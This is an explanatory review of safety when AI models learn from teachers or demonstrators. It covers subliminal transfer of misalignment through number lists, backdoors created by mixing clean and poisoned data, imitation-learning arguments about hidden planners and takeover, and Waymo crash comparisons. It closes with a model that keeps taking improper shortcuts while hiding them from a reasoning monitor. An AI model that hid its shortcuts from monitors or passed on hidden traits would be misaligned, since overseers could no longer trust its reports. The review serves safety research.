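In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a student model trained on number lists from a teacher that prefers owls develops the same preference. They asked other language models to find the trait in the data, without success. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) repeated the experiment with a strict filter that kept only lists of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with consistent punctuation, collecting 30,000 lists for each animal. After training, the Llama students named the teacher's favourite animal almost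 100% of the time.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with numbers in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* and found that 29.55% of a student's responses were malicious.

### Why a shared starting model matters

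Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), imitating the teacher on any task tends to move the student's weights in the same direction that the teacher's moved.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix showing how much each weight affects each output. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

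Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A small step therefore never moves the student opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the input. Replacing questions about owls with lists of numbers affects the size of the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change, but cannot make it negative.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its fondness for owls is u, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. Raising u to 1 produces a teacher that is fond of owls, and its u + v is also 1. A student that starts at 0 and learns to match that sum will raise both weights equally, to 0.5, so it becomes half as fond of owls as the teacher, although its training data never mentioned them. If the student were a different model whose numbers depended on v − u, matching the same value of 1 would lower its u to −0.5, and it would like owls less than before.

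Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They used small Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers. The last column gives the median increase, in percentage points, among the runs where it did.

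| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models of different sizes and designs, and the largest increase between models that differed in both was 61.1 points.

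### How the trait gets through

Prompting a teacher to love owls slightly changes how often it writes each number. Liu and colleagues measure this with a *preference gap*, which is the log probability of a response with the prompt minus its log probability with a neutral prompt. For the teacher's own responses, the average gap equals the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so it cannot be negative. If the prompt raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.2%, the average gap is only about 0.0002 per number, but over 100,000 numbers it adds up to 19. No single list of numbers looks unusual, but the data as a whole are over 100 million times more likely with the owl prompt than with the neutral one.

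The effect on the student also accumulates. Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.05 to 0.27) between an example's gap and its immediate effect on the student. When they grouped examples by gap and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was much stronger (0.77 to 0.85).

Blank and colleagues found that the owl prompt acts much like steering the model with a fixed vector, and that training gives the student a similar vector. Cancelling the vector while the teacher wrote its lists removed nearly all the effect. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

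Other results complicate this account. Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector in students whose teacher had been steered directly, but not in students whose teacher had been prompted. They argue that the signal travels through accidental connections in the network. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful connections, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found most of the signal in the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

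The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers often train in place of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer in that case. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions). One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 0.9% with another. A safety test that used a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss such a trait.

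### Three ways to learn from an unsafe teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give the most direct comparison of a student's safety with its teacher's. They made a safe Llama model into an unsafe teacher by training it on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started as a copy of the original safe model and learned from the teacher in one of three ways:

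- *Copying* trains the student on the teacher's responses.
- *Off-policy distillation* uses the same responses, but the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- *On-policy distillation* has the student write the responses, while the teacher supplies only the probability of each token that the student wrote.

The prompts were harmless, and a Gemini model removed any misaligned responses from the teacher's output. The table shows the share of test responses that were misaligned but coherent. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

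| Method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Training made every student less safe, but each was still safer than its teacher because it had started out much safer, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Filtering also barely changed the final rate of misalignment in a separate test of on-policy distillation, where the team removed misaligned responses from the student's own writing before training on it.

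The mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment, even though there were about six times as many of them. But misalignment still transferred when the team replaced the teacher's solutions with correct reference solutions, which contained nothing for a content filter to remove. Students that learned the teacher's probabilities on these solutions were misaligned 21.8% of the time, more than three times the original rate.

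The team used two unsafe Qwen models to separate the effects of the teacher and the text. One was trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries, and either could write the responses while the other supplied the probabilities. The student's average misalignment changed by less than 4 percentage points when the team switched which model wrote the responses, but by 35 to 40 points when they switched which model supplied the probabilities.

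### Can a safe teacher repair an unsafe student?

Askin and colleagues also reversed the experiment by giving a misaligned student a safe teacher. All three methods brought the student's misalignment close to the original model's level without any filtering. The safe teacher could even repair the student using the kind of harmful responses that had made it unsafe, because the teacher's probabilities, rather than the text itself, determined how training changed the student.

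Safe teachers repaired students more completely than misaligned teachers corrupted them, since a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, the safe teacher may mostly have restored behaviour that the student had recently lost, and a model that had never been safe could be harder to fix. The source of the data mattered less in a related experiment, where ordinary training on safe example responses brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the examples came from a different subject or task.

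### When clean data strengthen a hidden trait

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke and colleagues, shows that adding clean examples to a dataset that might contain harmful ones can backfire. In one experiment, the poisoned data were lists of numbers connected with a habit of answering in German, and their prompts contained a trigger. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. Adding clean lists, without the trigger or the trait, created a *backdoor*, meaning that the student answered in German when the trigger appeared. With the number of poisoned lists fixed, adding more clean ones strengthened the effect.

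They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the trait is a + b × trigger, where the trigger is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Poisoned lists all have the trigger, so they show only that a + b = 1, and training tends to tie the trait to writing lists. Clean lists without the trigger show that a = 0, so b = 1 and the trait is tied to the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened it but did not eliminate it. A filter that misses some of the poisoned examples could therefore leave a more dangerous mixture than the poisoned examples alone.

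*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### When is a content filter enough?

The case for relying on a filter is strongest when a model learns from its own responses under the same prompt. The teacher and student are then identical, so Δ is 0 and there is no hidden difference to pass on. Only the filter's choices can change the model, which is consistent with Azarbal and colleagues' finding that hacking fell when they kept the prompt in place. The filter still has to judge the whole response, including any reasoning, because training reinforces all of it.

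As with human data, filtering may be enough when the danger lies in specific information, provided that the student is trained on text from an unrelated model. Liu and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, found that hidden traits pass much less easily between different models. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. They also selected examples from real preference data that encouraged flattery or misalignment, and these affected other models too.

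The source of the training data matters most when the teacher has an unsafe trait and shares the student's starting model, especially if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. This arrangement is convenient for a company that trains several specialists from one model and then combines them, as Reflection did. It should help a safety teacher pass on its caution, but a capable teacher could pass on its faults the same way.

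A developer who has to use a teacher that may be unsafe can use the student's starting model to look for hidden traits in the teacher's data. Hu and colleagues search for a prompt that makes the starting model as likely as possible to produce the data, then have the model put that prompt into words. On number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Liu and colleagues instead penalise the student during training if it drifts towards a known trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Their method works only for traits that the developer has thought to measure. The finished student therefore still needs safety tests, both with the prompts used in training and with others, and a comparison with the model it started from.

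## What can go wrong when a learner departs from its demonstrators?

A learner can be safer than its demonstrators only by acting differently from them, but this can create dangers that their behaviour never revealed. Demonstrators avoid many disasters without knowing it. A factory operator who always opens two valves in the same order may not know that the reverse order would burst a pipe. A learner that copies the operator also avoids the accident, even if no rule or label marks the reverse order as dangerous.

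How much of this protection a learner loses depends on how it departs from its demonstrators. If a developer keeps the safest half of the demonstrators' trajectories and the learner reproduces them perfectly, no event can be more than twice as common as it was among the demonstrators. A disaster that occurred in one in a million of the demonstrators' trajectories would occur in at most two in a million of the learner's.

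A learner that follows the majority vote of its demonstrators at each step can combine common actions into a sequence that is rare among them. Suppose the most common action has a 60% share at each of 20 independent steps. The learner takes all 20 of these actions every time, but only about one demonstrator run in 27,000 would do so, so the combination may be almost untested. Training for a high learned reward can also lead the learner to take actions that no demonstrator took, because over-optimisation can favour them.

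When disasters are rare, a learner that closely copies its demonstrators may still be much less safe than they are. If its runs match theirs 99% of the time, the other 1% could all be disasters, even if the demonstrators caused a disaster in only one run in a million.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses this problem with a learner that acts alone only when it is confident that the demonstrator might do the same. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator to choose. The paper's guarantee covers a single run that never restarts, whereas earlier guarantees assumed that the task restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

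The learner begins with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight that reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights, so that policies that predicted the demonstrator's past choices well gain weight.
2. It ranks the policies and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and those ranked above it.
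3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
4. It picks an action with these probabilities, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose two policies remain. One brakes 90% of the time and swerves 10%, while the other brakes 60% of the time and accelerates 40%. The learner brakes on its own 60% of the time and asks for help the other 40%. It never swerves or accelerates unless the demonstrator chooses to. This is a kind of pessimism about what the demonstrator would do.

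Cohen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's true policy always stays among the kept ones with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 1% and α is 0.0001, this probability is at least 99%. They also prove that the learner asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and k is the number of possible actions, then over an unlimited run

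expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ k(24/w + 12)/α³.

Their main theorem shows that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the learner acts, as long as the true policy stays among the kept policies.

The formulas are far too loose to certify a real system. With two actions and the values above, they would still hold if the learner were certain to ask on nearly 5 quadrillion steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, the limit on a disaster's probability falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it has millions of zeros after the decimal point.

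The learner did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible policies and received roughly 12,300 requests. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 490 times per run, and no client quit.

The guarantee also requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the initial list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The engineer has to estimate w to choose α. The demonstrator has to be available, and the learner needs enough time to ask for help, which a car does not have when it is about to hit something.

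This kind of learner also keeps the demonstrator's ordinary faults. If the demonstrator speeds on 30% of trips, the learner eventually speeds on about 30% too. Conservative imitation is meant to prevent disasters the demonstrator almost never causes, but it doesn't prevent accidents the demonstrator causes regularly.

### Could an imitator contain a planner?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that staying close to human demonstrators probably avoids the most extreme risk, an AI that takes control of humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be imitating humans very badly, while an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They contrast this with AI systems that learn to plan over the long term for a reward,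 whose training makes them as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger raised an objection to this kind of argument. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible learner that predicts those decisions well should develop something like an internal planning process. But it is unlikely to recover exactly the right process. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the learner infers a planner with no time limit. Such a planner might seek power as a means to its goals, which a person with a shorter horizon would have no reason to do. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and suggested that the errors might be harmless or that engineers could restrict the learner to models that do not plan.

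One version of the objection is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler explanation of human behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all its data, and it would be odd if the best explanation were that people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few. The data also contain no examples of perfect planning in the dangerous sense. For example, people who care a lot about the wording of a paper do not take over the world to make sure it turns out well. If a slightly different model would fit the data better, training should move the learner towards it.

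The reply works best when the data include tasks on which the two planners would choose differently. Suppose people plan ten steps ahead, but every recorded task lasts eight steps. A planner with a ten-step horizon and one with no limit would make identical choices on every recorded task and differ only on tasks longer than ten steps. Recording some of those longer tasks would distinguish the two, so this part of the dispute depends on which tasks the data include.

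A more worrying possibility is that the network contains a planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation would produce one. First, a process inside the network has only ever influenced the network's predictions, so it doesn't need beliefs about a lasting outside world that it could control. Second, to survive training, the planner would have to let another part of the network do the imitating and then approve the result. A fixed "yes" could work just as well, so training should tend to replace the planner. They are less confident in the second reason because it depends on the network's design.

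Their conclusion covers only extinction and only systems that imitate well. An imitator could still cause the accidents that people cause. The argument also gets weaker when developers further train an imitator for reward, because the system is then no longer trained only to resemble people.

### Does safe behaviour carry over to new tasks?

Even if a demonstrator is perfectly safe, a learner has nothing to copy on a task that the demonstrator never performed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether safety carries over to new tasks as easily as competence does. The paper compares students that imitate a safe teacher with students that imitate a teacher that ignores safety.

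The theory uses a simple control problem, in which a controller must keep a system close to a target without using too much effort. A matrix Q defines the task by setting how much each kind of deviation matters. The unsafe teacher uses the best controller for random disturbances, and the safe teacher uses the best controller for the worst possible disturbances.

To compare the two, they look at how sharply each controller K changes when the task changes. The *Lipschitz constant* of a mapping, written Lip, is its largest change in output per unit change in input. Under certain technical conditions,

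Lip(K_safe) ≥ [a³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe).

‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ how strongly the controls affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how small the penalty on effort is. The number a, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these three quantities coincide.

If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1 and ‖A‖ is 0.01, the multiplier is 1/0.06, or about 17. The safe controller can then change at least 17 times as sharply as the unsafe one. In the worst case, a student would need training tasks 17 times closer together to predict the safe controller as well as the unsafe one, which means 17 times as many tasks if they differ in one respect and 289 times as many if they differ in two. But if ‖A‖ is 0.2, the multiplier is only 0.83, so the theorem does not show that safety is harder to learn. In numerical tests, the safe controller's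 constant was consistently higher, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students in three settings. The first was the control problem. In the second, a simulated four-rotor drone flew to different targets. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another withstood the worst pushes possible from a force of limited strength. In the third, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to manage customer records in a simulated web browser by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had rules in its prompt, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses.

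The table shows how far the students' actions were from their teachers'. The scales differ between settings, so only comparisons within a setting are meaningful.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Drone | Safe (avoids forbidden regions) | 0.6 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.7 | 194 |
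| Drone | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On new tasks, the error with a safe teacher was about 120 times as high as with an unsafe one in the control problem, six to eight times as high for the drone, and 1.5 times as high for the language model. The differences on training tasks were small by comparison, so good results there were little help in predicting the errors on new tasks.

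These errors measure how poorly a student imitates its teacher, not how much harm it causes, so a student that copies a safe teacher badly may still be safer than a faithful copy of a reckless one. The study also leaves out students that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Still, its results give developers a reason to test safety separately on new tasks, even when a learner already performs those tasks competently.

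### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, which offers a rare chance to compare deployed machines with people. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, divided crashes into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase over the human benchmarks in any of them.

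Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo collected and analysed these figures itself, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'.

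How much less often Waymo's cars crash depends on where they drive and which human drivers they are compared with. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there was little data. The San Francisco figure may understate the improvement, because the human drivers came from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Waymo's own analysis adjusts for where its cars drive.

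Unusual driving can also affect other people on the road. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, possibly because drivers following a Waymo car expect it to behave like a person and are too close when it brakes unexpectedly. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) considers whether abrupt braking causes such crashes, but finds no sign of it in how the automated cars were moving when they were hit.

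### How much of the improvement comes from learning?

None of these studies compares Waymo's software with its demonstrators. The human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a company can choose to learn from better ones. If impaired drivers accounted for a tenth of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, the average crash rate would be 1.9 times the rate of unimpaired drivers. A perfect copy of an unimpaired driver would then crash 47% less often than average but be no safer than its demonstrator.

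Sensors give the software another advantage. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, which relies on company material, Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four laser scanners and six radars, and can detect objects up to about 500 metres away. A computer also doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, and engineers can program it to obey speed limits. The software can have all these advantages without having learned to drive better than its demonstrators.

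*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the latest models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

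Waymo also limits where its cars go. The crash comparisons leave out motorways for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Researchers cannot tell how much this difference affects the comparison without knowing how many miles each group drove on such roads. The results do not show how Waymo's cars would compare with human drivers on an icy motorway.

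Waymo's cars also rely on remote staff for guidance in unusual situations, such as when a police officer is directing traffic. The company's chief safety officer disclosed this in Senate testimony in February 2026, according to *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance*. Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the combined system is safer partly because it can request human guidance.

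Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang compared fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars from several companies with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. When they had passengers, someone was hurt in 43.8% of crashes, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap.

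Automation does not guarantee these benefits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Software quality matters, but a well-designed program's safety could come from its rules, its training or both.

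The clearest way to isolate the effect of learning would be to put differently trained software in otherwise identical cars. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo did something similar in simulation, with driving policies trained on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations that the data covered. Adding reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a reward, reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%.

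This supports the idea that a signal about safety can improve on plain copying, but the comparison was with a learner that only imitates, not with the human drivers. Waymo's crash figures show that the whole service is safer than ordinary driving. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning, because they don't include how much of the deployed software learned in this way.

### How a measured gain can mislead

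Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that this chance would be at most 5% if p were exactly one in a million. That is about three million trials. If one failure occurs, the required number rises to about 4.7 million.

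Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so by the same calculation, about 14 million miles without one would show a lower rate. If they had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing a lower rate of fatal crashes would take about 300 million miles without one, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo's miles also involved several versions of the software, and a new version could fail in ways that older ones did not.

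Trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer tests a million prompts, made up of 1,000 versions of each of 1,000 requests. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials. If none of them fails, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for the kinds of request tested.

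Choosing the version with the best test result can also make a learner look safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one 100 times. At least one version will almost certainly have no failures, although it is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen version again on new cases would expose the mistake.

Comparisons can also fail because the two crash counts include different kinds of crashes. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report even trivial contact involving automated cars, while people leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the 736 automated-car crashes in their sample might have been serious enough for a person to report. Counting all 736 would have made the automated cars' crash rate look more than four times as high.

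A lower failure count can also hide new failures. Suppose demonstrators fail in 100 cases out of 10,000, and a learner fixes 90 of these but fails in 30 others that the demonstrators handled safely. The total falls from 100 to 40, but three-quarters of the learner's failures are new. People who knew the demonstrators' weaknesses may not be watching for these new failures. A developer can find them by comparing the learner and its demonstrators on the same inputs.

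Finally, training can improve a model's test results without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model takes improper shortcuts on 30 of 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its written reasoning. The developer then penalises any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. After training, the model might still take 30 shortcuts but mention only five. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would show a 75% improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 10 to 25.
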